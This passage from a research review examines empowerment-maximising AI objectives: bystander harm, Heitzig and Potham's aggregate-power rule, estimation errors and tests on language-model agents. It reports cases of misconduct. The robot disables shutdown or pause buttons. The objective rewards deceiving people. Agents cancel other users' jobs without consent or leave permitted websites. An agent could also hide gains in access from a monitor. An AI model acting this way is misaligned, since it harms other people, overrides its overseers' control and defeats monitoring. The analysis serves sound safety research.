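- Many human desires, including those for status, knowledge and fun, are themselves approximations to empowerment that evolution produced. The main exception is sex.
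- People's specific values will change, and errors in a model of those values grow over time. Empowerment remains useful however the values change.
- A very capable AI will need to estimate its own empowerment in order to plan, and will need models of people in order to predict them. It could therefore estimate people's empowerment too.
- Designers should therefore make the AI maximise people's empowerment instead of its own, and don't need to give it a detailed account of human values.

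The first premise is a form of instrumental convergence and shares its problems. Tarsney shows that no single ranking of options by power can predict what all agents will prefer, which is especially relevant here because the AI would have to choose one ranking for everybody. The last premise makes the proposal easier to build but harder to check. Cannell accepts that an AI seeking power for itself and one seeking it for people would behave alike at first, since both would gather knowledge and resources.

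Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, disputes the second premise. He argues that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake, although evolution may have given them a taste for fun because playful animals tended to end up with more options. Byrnes points out that rats still play after surgeons remove their cortex, so the urge to play probably doesn't come from calculating later advantages.

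Byrnes argues that confusing fun with power can do harm even if the two usually go together, because a strong optimiser would find the cases where they don't. Suppose a system of automatic contracts coordinated people better than trust and friendship do. An AI that maximised people's power would have a reason to introduce the contracts and remove people's desire for friendship. People would then have more control over the world, but Byrnes thinks they would have lost something that made the control worth having.

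Byrnes also objects that people have to give up some power to get anything else. Someone who uses their savings for a wedding has fewer options afterwards, so an AI that always wants people to have more control later would have a reason to discourage the wedding every year. Cannell replies that the AI could maximise the control people will have by a certain date, such as 2048, and be indifferent to what they do with it after that. Byrnes agrees that a fixed date would solve this particular problem. Until that date, however, the AI would still have a reason to oppose most spending.

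Du and colleagues encountered a small version of this conflict in a user study where people tried to land a simulated spacecraft in the game *Lunar Lander* with a copilot program that could alter their commands. The copilot's reward included a bonus for the person's empowerment, since a stable craft is easier to control. A moderate bonus helped people land. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode them and kept the craft hovering, because a craft on the ground can't move.

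Cannell regards this as a result of the game's short horizon. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot went on living after a safe landing, landing would preserve the most options. This is a good reply for spacecraft, but it doesn't help when people choose something that permanently reduces their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of having a child, which leaves a family with far fewer places to go on holiday. They don't want assistants to hinder people who want children.

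Cannell partly agrees, conceding that empowerment approximates only the long-term part of what people value. Someone who eats an expensive meal alone at home, for example, does give up future options for present pleasure. Cannell therefore proposes combining empowerment with a learned model of people's short-term values, and learning from people how much weight to give the future.

Combining empowerment with learned short-term values brings back some of the inference that empowerment was meant to avoid, although Cannell expects short-term values to be much easier to learn than long-term ones. Byrnes suspects that if the AI learned values well enough, the empowerment objective would be superfluous or even harmful. An AI that wanted people to flourish would give them more power whenever that helped, and would have no reason to object when they used it up.

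### When people misuse their control

Even someone who does want more control may want it for a bad purpose. In the earlier example of a valve that lets either clean or polluted water into a town's supply, access to the valve gives an engineer and a poisoner 1 bit of control each, so an assistant that maximises control has the same reason to help both.

Inferring rewards wouldn't prevent this by itself, because an assistant that correctly inferred the poisoner's goal and pursued it would be worse than one that merely opened the valve room. But the designer could use the assistant's estimate of the goal to make it refuse. A designer who relies on empowerment alone has to decide in advance which kinds of control are too dangerous for the assistant to give anyone.

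The person who runs the assistant can misuse it as well. Myers and colleagues note that reversing the sign of their objective is trivial and would produce a system that minimises someone's control, which a government could use against its political opponents. Ellis and colleagues mention a third possibility, an assistant trained to empower itself, which would seek power in general. People can also get hurt when the user isn't malicious, because helping one person gain control can reduce another's, as the title of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* indicates.

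## What happens to bystanders when one user's control is maximised

Suppose a box traps an assistant's user in a corner, and the assistant can only push it into the entrance of a hallway that someone else needs. An assistant that maximises the user's control will push the box there. The other person is a bystander, someone the assistant affects but doesn't serve. The assistant's objective doesn't include the bystander, so it gains nothing from the bystander's loss, unlike the adversaries in the dungeons, which reduced the player's control on purpose.

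In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied how often assistants that maximise one user's control harm bystanders. The 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, includes a formal definition and a larger set of tests.

### Measuring a bystander's loss

A bystander may have little control for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. The definition therefore compares the assistant with a reference assistant in the same surroundings. Let $J_B(\pi_A)$ be the bystander's expected empowerment, added up over time, when the assistant follows policy $\pi_A$. The bystander's disempowerment is

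$$D_B(\pi_A, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

and the assistant disempowers the bystander if this number is above zero.

Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander can depend on the baseline used for comparison. If a box already blocks the hallway, an assistant that leaves it there does not disempower the bystander compared with an assistant that does nothing, but it does compared with one that moves boxes at random and so sometimes clears the hallway.

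Yang and colleagues prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. They call an action a local tradeoff if it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be the minimum number of extra times, on balance, that the trained assistant chooses such actions compared with the reference assistant. Let $\epsilon$ be the most that all other differences between the two assistants could give back to the bystander. Then

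$$D_B \ge \eta\,\delta_B - \epsilon,$$

so the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever $\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon$. For example, if each blocked passage costs the bystander 0.5 bits and the trained assistant blocks four more passages than the reference, the loss from blocking is at least 2 bits. If everything else gives back at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 bits worse off.

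The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, which doesn't depend on the size of the user's gain, $\delta_U$. The theorem gives a reason to look for bottlenecks that the assistant can close. Closing one is a local tradeoff if it shrinks the set of places the bystander can reach, reduces the bystander's empowerment and increases the user's. The theorem doesn't show that an assistant will learn to choose local tradeoffs, and experiments are needed to find out whether assistants do so often.

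### Boxes, hallways and freezing

Disempower-Grid is a set of small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal and earn a separate reward for reaching it. They can stand on the same goal tile, so one reaching it doesn't block the other. Neither can move boxes, and the assistant doesn't know their goals.

The 2025 paper used one hand-designed grid for each of four sets of abilities:

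| What the assistant can do | What it learned |
|---|---|
| Walk around and push or pull boxes | It pushed a box into the bystander's hallway and never pulled it back |
| Walk around and only push boxes | It helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much |
| Move any box without having a body | It increased the user's control and reduced the bystander's |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze the bystander more often as training went on |

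The bystander lost control whether the assistant maximised an estimate of the user's empowerment, the number of states the user could reach, the entropy of the user's later state or the variance used by *AvE*. In the first grid, the assistant could have helped the user just as much without harming the bystander by stepping aside and leaving the box alone, but its objective scored that option no higher than the harmful one.

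For the revised paper, Yang and colleagues generated 100 five-by-five layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They measured empowerment over three steps, with an assistant that acted at random as the baseline. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, maximising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 per cent of layouts. Under goal inference, where the assistant instead helps the user with a particular goal, the rate was 96 per cent.

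An explicit goal can therefore be worse for bystanders than a controllability objective, probably because the empowerment estimate models the bystander as moving at random. Freezing a randomly moving bystander makes the user's future somewhat more predictable but leaves a fixed obstacle, so the estimate may hardly improve. An assistant rewarded when the user arrives learns from the bystander's actual behaviour. A bystander heading for a goal may reach a narrow passage before the user, and freezing prevents that. If this explanation is right, the 27 per cent figure depends on the assumption of random movement, and an empowerment maximiser that modelled bystanders as moving purposefully might freeze them much more often.

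The estimate is also crude because it measures how much the person's next action reveals about their position three steps later, while treating their remaining moves as random. In a long corridor where a person can step left, stay or step right, two-step empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. A two-step version of the estimate gives only 0.61 bits, because it treats the person's second move as noise. The estimate is a lower bound on empowerment. Yang and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on effective empowerment, but a user who always stands still has 0 bits of effective empowerment, and the estimate can be higher than that.

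The layouts also make disempowerment more likely. The program that generates them starts the user in a spot with few exits, puts boxes beside that spot, and places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. The assistant therefore begins with a user who needs help and a bystander with something to lose. The disempowerment rates are useful for comparing objectives, but they don't indicate how often a household robot would get in someone's way.

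### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 layouts with a key that each person had to collect before going to the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of the layouts.

This rate is higher than those in the main tests because the 110 layouts are variations of a single hand-designed grid. Only the key and goal moved, while the walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same, so the assistant could usually block the same hallway. In all four exceptions, the goal was in the hallway and prevented the assistant from pushing the box across.

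The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment during training in 52 per cent of the 106 affected layouts and had no significant effect in the other 48 per cent. The bystander received more reward than with the assistant that served only the user, but the user received less. In one layout that the paper shows in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on whom the assistant is for. Someone who buys a robot may want all of its effort, and the neighbours may object to that. In the grid where stepping aside worked just as well, a weaker rule would have been enough, under which the assistant considers the bystander's empowerment only when choosing between actions that are equally good for the user.

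Maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment can also fail to protect the bystander. If blocking the hallway raises the user's empowerment from 1 bit to 3 and lowers the bystander's from 1 bit to 0, the total rises from 2 bits to 3. The assistant therefore blocks the hallway, even though this leaves the bystander with no choices.

Outside grid worlds too, some people can lose out even when the total outcome is good. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave language-model agents ordinary tasks, with no empowerment objective. In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers each had an agent run a queue of jobs overnight, and the agents shared a budget that was too small. The agents could cancel or shrink each other's jobs. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet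 5 averaged 0.59, and Claude Opus 5 never did it. Runs with such interference usually completed work of greater total value than other runs of the same scenario, even though somebody's job had been cancelled or shrunk.

Paliskara and colleagues also compared these teams with one agent that served everybody. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result and the team 30 per cent. The team did worse partly because many agents in large teams never acted, so conflict doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, an agent that serves everybody needs some rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

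### An aggregate of many people's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed such a rule for a robot that affects many people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of a revised version from axioms.

The rule starts from Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, $I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C(g)^\zeta$, where $C(g)$ is a person's capability to reach goal $g$. They favour $\zeta = 2$, which gives more weight to reliable choices. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2(1 + 1) = 1$ bit. A person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits, although empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

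The next step combines everybody's power at a given moment:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

A person with little power adds a large term to the sum and so lowers $P$ a great deal, while a very powerful person adds almost nothing. The parameter $\xi$ controls how strongly the objective opposes inequality. With $\xi = 1$, the hallway example comes out differently:

| Situation | Sum of both people's power | Aggregate power $P$ |
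|---|---|---|
| Each person has 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| User has 3 bits, bystander has 0 | 3 bits | −0.17 bits |
| Each person has 1.5 bits | 3 bits | 0.5 bits |

A robot that maximises $P$ leaves the hallway open. The formula follows from a few conditions on how the aggregate should behave, together with some technical ones:

- It depends only on how much power people have, not on who they are.
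- It rises if anyone gains power and nobody loses any.
- It rises if power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order.
- Adding a person with unlimited power leaves it unchanged.
- Discounting everybody's capabilities by the same factor doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher.

These conditions determine the shape of the formula but not the value of $\xi$, which affects how well the objective protects a person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone has 1 bit of power and $k$ is at most $2^\xi - 1$, no gain to $k$ other people can make up for reducing one person's power to 0 bits.

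The 2025 proposal sets $\xi$ to 1. At that value, one person's gains cannot outweigh another's loss of their last choice, but two people's gains can if each rises above 2 bits of power. Preventing this requires a $\xi$ of about 10 when 1,000 other people gain, and about 33 when eight billion do. But at such values the objective depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power, so the robot would have little reason to help anyone else.

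The robot also has to compare the present with the future. In the simplest version, its long-term objective $L$ satisfies

$$2^{-L(s)} = 2^{-\eta P(s)} + \gamma_r\, \mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big],$$

where $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor. The right-hand side adds up a penalty for every moment, and the penalty grows steeply when aggregate power is low. The parameter $\eta$ (unrelated to the one in the theorem about bystanders) determines how strongly the robot avoids sacrificing power at one time for more at another.

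### Why the robot doesn't always take the best action

The robot maximises this objective only softly, choosing each action with probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's long-term score in bits. With $\beta_r = 5$, an action that scores 1 bit more than another is 32 times as likely. If these are the only two actions, the robot takes the worse one about 3 per cent of the time.

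Heitzig and Potham give two reasons for this. The robot's model of the world may be wrong, and the formula will almost certainly miss something important about power. A strict maximiser would favour the actions where the errors are largest, because those can appear the most empowering.

Soft maximisation has a drawback of its own, because a robot that can flip a switch that destroys the world will do so with some probability above zero. The supplement to the 2025 paper points this out and suggests making the robot expect to make more mistakes than it really does, so that it would stay further away from dangerous switches while still choosing carefully.

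### Safety properties, proved and expected

Heitzig and Potham prove four results about simplified situations:

- **Limited choice.** If people make more mistakes when they have more options, the robot offers a limited number. With a rationality parameter of 3 and $\zeta = 2$, it offers about 19.
- **Confirmation.** If a person chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, the robot asks for confirmation once. This raises the person's capability to get what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking twice would lower it slightly because of the delay.
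- **Commitment.** A strictly maximising robot does at least as well if it commits itself in advance to what it would have done anyway, because a rational person can then plan around it.
- **Shutdown.** In most cases the robot lets a person pause it but disables a button that would destroy it.

The last result may worry people who want to be able to remove a system permanently. The robot protects itself because the person would lose its help for good. In one calculated example, where a person can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot disables even the pause button if it expects the person to press it more than about one time in eleven. A robot that overestimates its own usefulness would resist being paused more often.

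All four proofs concern a single person, so they don't cover how the robot would treat a bystander. The only experiment in the 2025 paper also has one person, behind a locked door in a small grid world. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

The claims about how the robot treats several people are mostly expectations, supported by small worked examples. The robot is expected to follow social norms, since people reach more of their goals when they can predict one another. It is also expected to divide resources equally if each extra unit adds no more power than the one before. But if a whole unit gives a person 1 bit of power and half a unit gives only a quarter of a bit, then with $\xi = 1$ the robot gives everything to one person, despite its aversion to inequality.

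Another example in the 2025 paper shows that the objective can reward deception. Two people each have one goal and choose whether to cooperate. If both have correct beliefs about each other, one cooperates and reaches their goal one time in three, while the other defects and always succeeds. If the robot makes each person falsely expect the other to defect, both cooperate, and each succeeds three times in four. The objective favours the lie because it helps the person who would otherwise succeed less often. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for making people's beliefs less accurate.

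### People who use their power against others

Some of a person's possible goals involve taking power from someone else. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because a victim's loss would increase inequality. But they acknowledge that they did not study how people influence each other's power.

Suppose two neighbours have 3 bits of power each, and the robot can give one of them a tool that raises their power to 4 bits but also lets them lock the other up, leaving that person with 0 bits. If the robot treats 16 goals as equally likely and only one involves using the tool this way, it gives the lock-up a probability of 1/16. With $\xi$ and $\eta$ at 1, and counting only one later moment, the expected penalty is 0.250 without the tool and 0.242 with it, so the robot hands the tool over. With $\xi = 2$, the penalties are 0.031 and 0.081,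 so it refuses.

The robot forms no beliefs about people's real goals, so neither decision depends on what the neighbour intends, as with the engineer and the poisoner. With a higher $\xi$, the robot is more cautious, but it also denies the tool to people who would use it harmlessly.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot learns which goals people are likely to have and weights their capabilities accordingly. Its forecasts could then take a person's apparent intentions into account. Like Cannell's proposal to learn people's short-term values, this brings back some goal inference.

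They also describe a way to use aggregate power as a constraint. The robot would serve its user, for instance by inferring what the user wants, but could take only those actions that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big] \le \frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}.$$

The right-hand side is the total penalty if aggregate power stayed at its present level forever, so the constraint rules out actions expected to make the long-run total worse than that. This would let an assistant favour its user without ignoring everyone else. But the constraint applies to the aggregate and not to each person, so with $\xi = 1$ the assistant could still take away a bystander's last choice if its user and one other person gained enough.

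## How the two kinds of objective are tested and compared

Most comparisons of reward and control use a measure that favours one of the two objectives. In the fork example, the agent that maximises reward earns more points, while the agent that maximises empowerment has more empowerment. Comparing them on either measure alone judges one agent on something it was not trying to maximise.

One way to compare the two kinds of objective is to record many agents and calculate several measures afterwards. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, did this for 26 pairings of an agent with a game, using three Atari games and *Minecraft*. Some agents had trained on the game's score, some on a reward for novelty and some on both, while others acted at random or did nothing. Across the pairings, one-step effective empowerment had a correlation of 0.41 with the score and 0.66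 with the overlap between the screens the agent reached and those human players reached. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, two agents had high empowerment and low scores. Empowerment and score are therefore poor substitutes for each other, at least for agents like these. None of the agents had trained on empowerment, so the correlations don't show how an agent trained on it would score.

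*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) compared adults, children and agents in *Crafter*, a survival game similar to *Minecraft*. An agent with a reward designed around the game's achievements beat agents with intrinsic rewards on most measures of exploration. It also matched adults on the average number of achievements per episode, but this measure was very similar to the agent's own reward.

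### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score | How well the agent does at the task as the designer wrote it | Whether the score matches the designer's purpose |
| Win rate | How often the agent beats particular opponents | How it would do against others |
| Survival time | Whether the agent avoids losing all control | Whether it does anything useful while alive |
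| Loss to a best-responding opponent | How much an opponent can gain by knowing the agent's policy | How likely the agent is to meet such an opponent |
| The agent's own empowerment | How much control it has over what its sensor registers | Whether any of the outcomes is worth having |
| Other agents' empowerment | Whether the agent's behaviour costs others control | Whether they had any use for the options they lost |

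The loss to a best-responding opponent, often called exploitability, is the hardest of these to measure. In a two-player zero-sum game with minimax value $V$, it is

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = V - \min_o V_\pi(o),$$

where $V_\pi(o)$ is the agent's expected return against opponent policy $o$. In rock, paper, scissors, an agent that always plays rock has a loss of 1, and one that plays each move a third of the time has a loss of 0. In a large game nobody can search every opponent policy, so researchers train an attacker, as they did against KataGo. The attacker's success shows only that the loss is at least so large, because a better attacker may exist.

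### Estimating empowerment from data

Measuring empowerment is also difficult outside small worlds with known rules. The simplest method is to record what follows each action and treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With few observations, this tends to overstate control. Suppose two buttons have no effect on a lamp that glows red or green at random. If a program presses each button once, the colours differ half the time, and in those cases the buttons seem to control the lamp completely. The estimate averages 0.5 bits, although the true value is 0. With ten presses of each button, the average falls to about 0.04 bits.

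In a deterministic world, trying only some of the possible action sequences makes the estimate too low, because the program misses outcomes. A sample of 100 sequences can't give an estimate above $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, however many states the agent can reach.

Lidayan and colleagues assumed that an untried action could lead to any state with equal probability, which implies little control over the outcome. They then summed empowerment over all states, so players who had tried more actions in more situations tended to get higher totals. This may partly explain why players with higher empowerment also had higher exploration scores.

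When there are too many states to count, a program can use a variational bound, which replaces an unknown probability with a neural network's guess. One such bound averages the logarithm in Leibfried and colleagues' equation, with a network supplying $q$, the guess at the agent's action. Belikov shows that this bound falls short of the true mutual information by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the network's guesses. For example, with the lamp that shows the pressed button's colour nine times in ten, an agent that uses both buttons equally has 0.53 bits of mutual information. If the network gives the matching button a probability of only 0.7, the estimate is 0.36 bits. On average over fresh data, this kind of estimate can be too low but not too high. It also measures effective empowerment, which can itself be lower than empowerment.

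Adding up one-step estimates can miss control that actions have only in combination. Belikov's example is like a lamp that lights only if two successive button presses differ. If the agent presses at random, neither press alone provides any information about the lamp, so the one-step estimates add up to 0 bits. Together, the two presses determine whether it lights, so they provide 1 bit.

Contrastive estimates come from a matching task, like the one Myers and colleagues gave their networks, run on one batch of records at a time. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, point out that this estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With a batch of 64 the limit is 6 bits, so a screen that offers 256 pictures may appear no more controllable than one that offers 64. When the true value is above the limit, the error grows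 with it, according to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019).

Two other neural estimators, MINE and NWJ, have no such limit, but their estimates can vary widely. Song and Ermon prove that the variance of an NWJ estimate from $n$ samples is at least $(e^I - 1)/n$, even with a perfectly trained network, where $I$ is the true mutual information in natural-logarithm units. If the true value is 8 bits, an estimate from 64 samples has a standard deviation of at least 2.9 bits. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that any high-confidence lower bound on mutual information that works for every distribution needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the size of the bound.

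An inexact estimate would still be useful if it ranked states correctly. Song and Ermon therefore used images to test estimators for three basic properties. An estimate should be zero for unrelated images, should not rise when information is removed, and should be twice as large for two independent pairs as for one. None of the existing estimators they tested passed all three checks.

### When an agent trains on the estimate

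Errors do more harm when the estimate is also the agent's reward, because training favours behaviour that the estimate overrates. One such error comes from the matching task. If the mixed-up outcomes come from many different starting states, the network can match them using the starting state alone. Belikov shows that the estimate is then

$$I(S, A; S') = I(S; S') + I(A; S' \mid S).$$

Only the second term measures control. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start in any of 256 locked cells, and its actions have no effect. The first term is 8 bits because the agent's starting cell fully predicts its later cell, while the second term is 0. An agent trained on the sum may settle in a few predictable states.

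Underestimates can also distort behaviour. In methods that reward an agent for learning distinct skills, a network predicts from the state which skill the agent is using. With 16 equally likely skills, a familiar state that identifies the skill earns $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. In a new state, the network has no data to tell the skills apart, so it gives each a probability of 1/16 and the reward is 0. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that the agent therefore loses reward by exploring. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) finds the same problem when a designer adds such a bonus to a rare task reward, because the agent loses the bonus immediately and any gain from the task comes much later.

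*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) trains several networks and rewards the agent for reaching states where they disagree. The networks disagree most where they have little data, so this reward offsets the penalty for exploring. A more general precaution is to re-estimate the finished agent's empowerment with new data and a different method before reporting that the agent has gained control.

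### Finding rare rewards

An early use of estimated empowerment was to help agents find rewards they would rarely reach by chance. Kumar (2018), in *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation*, added a MINE estimate of empowerment to the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent regularly left the first room and earned points, while an agent trained on the score alone earned none. Kumar reports this in a single graph, without giving the number of runs.

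Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, ran a more careful test. They used small grid worlds that gave 1 point for reaching a goal and nothing before that, and compared three agents with the same basic learning algorithm:

- The first received only the game's reward.
- The second also received a bonus for novelty, based on how badly a network compressed and reconstructed what the agent sensed.
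- The third received a bonus similar to one-step effective empowerment. One network predicted the next sensor reading from the current one, and another also used the agent's action. The bonus was the amount by which knowing the action improved the prediction.

Each agent trained ten times on each task. The table shows the average number of frames, in millions, before an agent succeeded in eight episodes in a row. Runs that never reached eight in a row count as 10 million frames.

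| Task | Game reward only | With novelty bonus | With empowerment-like bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross three rooms with closed doors | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Find a key and unlock a door | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Fetch a key to reach a ball in a locked room | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Both bonuses helped greatly in the first task, and novelty helped more. In the second task, no difference was statistically significant until Massari and colleagues removed one unusual run, which put novelty ahead of the other two conditions. The empowerment-like bonus did best in the third task, but its lead over the game reward alone is weak evidence (p = 0.041). Massari and colleagues chose the direction of their one-sided tests after looking at the training curves, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

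The networks and the size of the bonus were also tuned by hand for each task, which may explain some of the differences. The game's reward still set the goal for all three agents, so the experiment tests whether empowerment helps agents find a reward, not whether it can replace one.

### How people explore a game

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as something living things might pursue, so the idea can also be tested on human behaviour. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2* in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to discover up to 720 elements. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, and the game gives no points.

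Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can produce in combination with others. "Human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to one. This measure counts options and is closer to mobility than to a channel capacity in bits. Since players don't know the results in advance, the researchers trained neural networks on the meanings of words and part of the game's rules to predict which combinations would work and what they would produce.

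They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried. Predicted empowerment had a coefficient of 0.38 in the regression, and a preference for rarely used elements had 0.22. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making elements with high empowerment. Recency had a much larger coefficient, 1.76, partly because recently used elements stayed on the screen. The effect of empowerment remained when the analysis included recency.

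A combination that fails produces nothing, so it has no empowerment. Players who only wanted their combinations to work would therefore seem to prefer empowerment. In two analyses designed to separate these two motives, the coefficients for empowerment were 0.08 and 0.12. Both were still statistically significant, but much of the original effect may have come from players choosing combinations they expected to work.

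Brändle and colleagues also ran an experiment with two smaller versions of the game, one with normal names and pictures and one with meaningless names and scrambled pictures. The coefficient was 0.30 for the 97 people who played the normal version and −0.05 for the 98 who played the scrambled one. This shows that people need knowledge of the world to pick empowering elements. Players of the scrambled game may still have wanted those elements, but they had no way of telling which ones they were.

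The results are also compatible with an ordinary reward. The experimenters paid participants for new elements, so an element that leads to 83 others was worth making for the money. Players of the online game received no payment, but someone who enjoys discoveries or wants to complete the collection would make the same choice. Having more options helps with many different goals (instrumental convergence), so seeking them is weak evidence that someone values them for their own sake.

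### Empowerment as a test of language models

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) ask whether empowerment can measure an agent's general ability when no task score is available. Their method, EELMA, uses records of what an agent read, what it did and what it read later. It adapts Myers and colleagues' contrastive method to text and, like that method, subtracts a score that leaves out the action from one that includes it. The subtraction avoids the error in the example with locked cells.

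However, the difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low. It can even be negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

In a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Song and colleagues could also calculate effective empowerment directly from counts. The rank correlation between these values and EELMA's estimates was between 0.80 and 0.94. When another model rephrased the grid world's descriptions, the counting method treated each phrasing as a new state and had a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

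They then applied it to WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, with four models. For three of the four types of website, the correlation between estimated empowerment and discounted reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and website type, the correlation was 0.39. With only 16 points, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

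The result also depends on which measure of performance one picks. These are the figures for three of the models on the copy of Reddit:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

GPT-4o had the highest discounted reward and the highest empowerment. o3 completed the most tasks but had the lowest empowerment. It took more steps, which lowered its discounted reward because discounting penalises delay.

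A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, had fairly high empowerment on the same site although it did badly at the tasks. In about 40 per cent of its runs it left the copy for outside websites, including the real Reddit, where it could reach many more pages. In a customer-service test where all the models failed nearly every task, smaller models had higher empowerment estimates than larger ones because they invented many different invalid commands and got a different error message for many of them. Both cases resemble the screen with 256 pictures, where an agent has a lot of control over something irrelevant to its task.

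Control that is irrelevant to the task can still matter for safety. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from one site, so that agents had to find a password and enter it. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.15 bits when agents typed a valid password and −0.11 when they typed an invalid one. A monitor could use such jumps to detect when an agent gains access to something, without a list of everything the agent might access. However, none of these agents had been trained to raise or lower the estimate. An agent trained to do so might learn to raise it by producing varied error messages or lower it by hiding a real gain in access.

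### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would give a reward maximiser and an empowerment maximiser the same environment, actions, sensors and knowledge of the rules. In the *Pac-Man* experiment, the empowerment maximiser had access to the ghosts' exact algorithm. An agent trained on score or survival would need the same access; otherwise, the test would mainly compare the agents' models of the ghosts.

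The agents also need equal computing power and matching horizons. Suppose there are five actions and the world is deterministic. An agent that greedily compares the five-step empowerment of five possible next states examines $5 \times 5^5 = 15{,}625$ action sequences. A reward maximiser that searches six steps ahead examines the same number, and both agents then consider the same six steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' comparison of path occupancy with empowerment did not match horizons in this way. For agents that learn, the equivalent is equal experience and equal tuning effort.

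The experimenter should then score both agents on every measure, including at least one that neither has maximised. For example, the experimenter could let the agents act for a while, reveal a new goal, and use the same planning program to try to reach it from each agent's current state. The goals should resemble ones that people actually have, because goals drawn at random from all states would favour the agent with more options, for the same reason that random rewards do in the power-seeking theorems.

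Finally, each agent should face four kinds of opponent:

| Opponent | What it tests |
|---|---|
| None | Whether the objective produces useful behaviour at all |
| Random | Whether the agent copes with disturbances |
| Fixed policy | Whether the agent can use an accurate opponent model |
| Trained to exploit the finished agent | How much the agent loses when an opponent looks for its weaknesses |

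An exploiting opponent trained only to lower the agent's score may not reduce the agent's control, and vice versa. For each of the two agents, the experimenter should therefore train one opponent to lower its score and another to reduce its control, with the same computing power for all four opponents.

None of the existing studies discussed here trained an attacker against an agent that maximised its own empowerment. Massari and colleagues used the same worlds for all their agents, but none of those agents maximised empowerment alone, and none had an opponent. Song and colleagues, Matusch and colleagues, and Lidayan and colleagues estimated the empowerment of agents that had trained on other objectives, again without opponents. The *Pac-Man* player faced ghosts with a fixed policy but had no rival trained on a reward. The game of tag compared helpers with both kinds of objective, but no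 pursuer trained against the finished helpers. Littman's challengers and the attackers in Go trained against finished agents, but those agents had all learned from an explicit reward.
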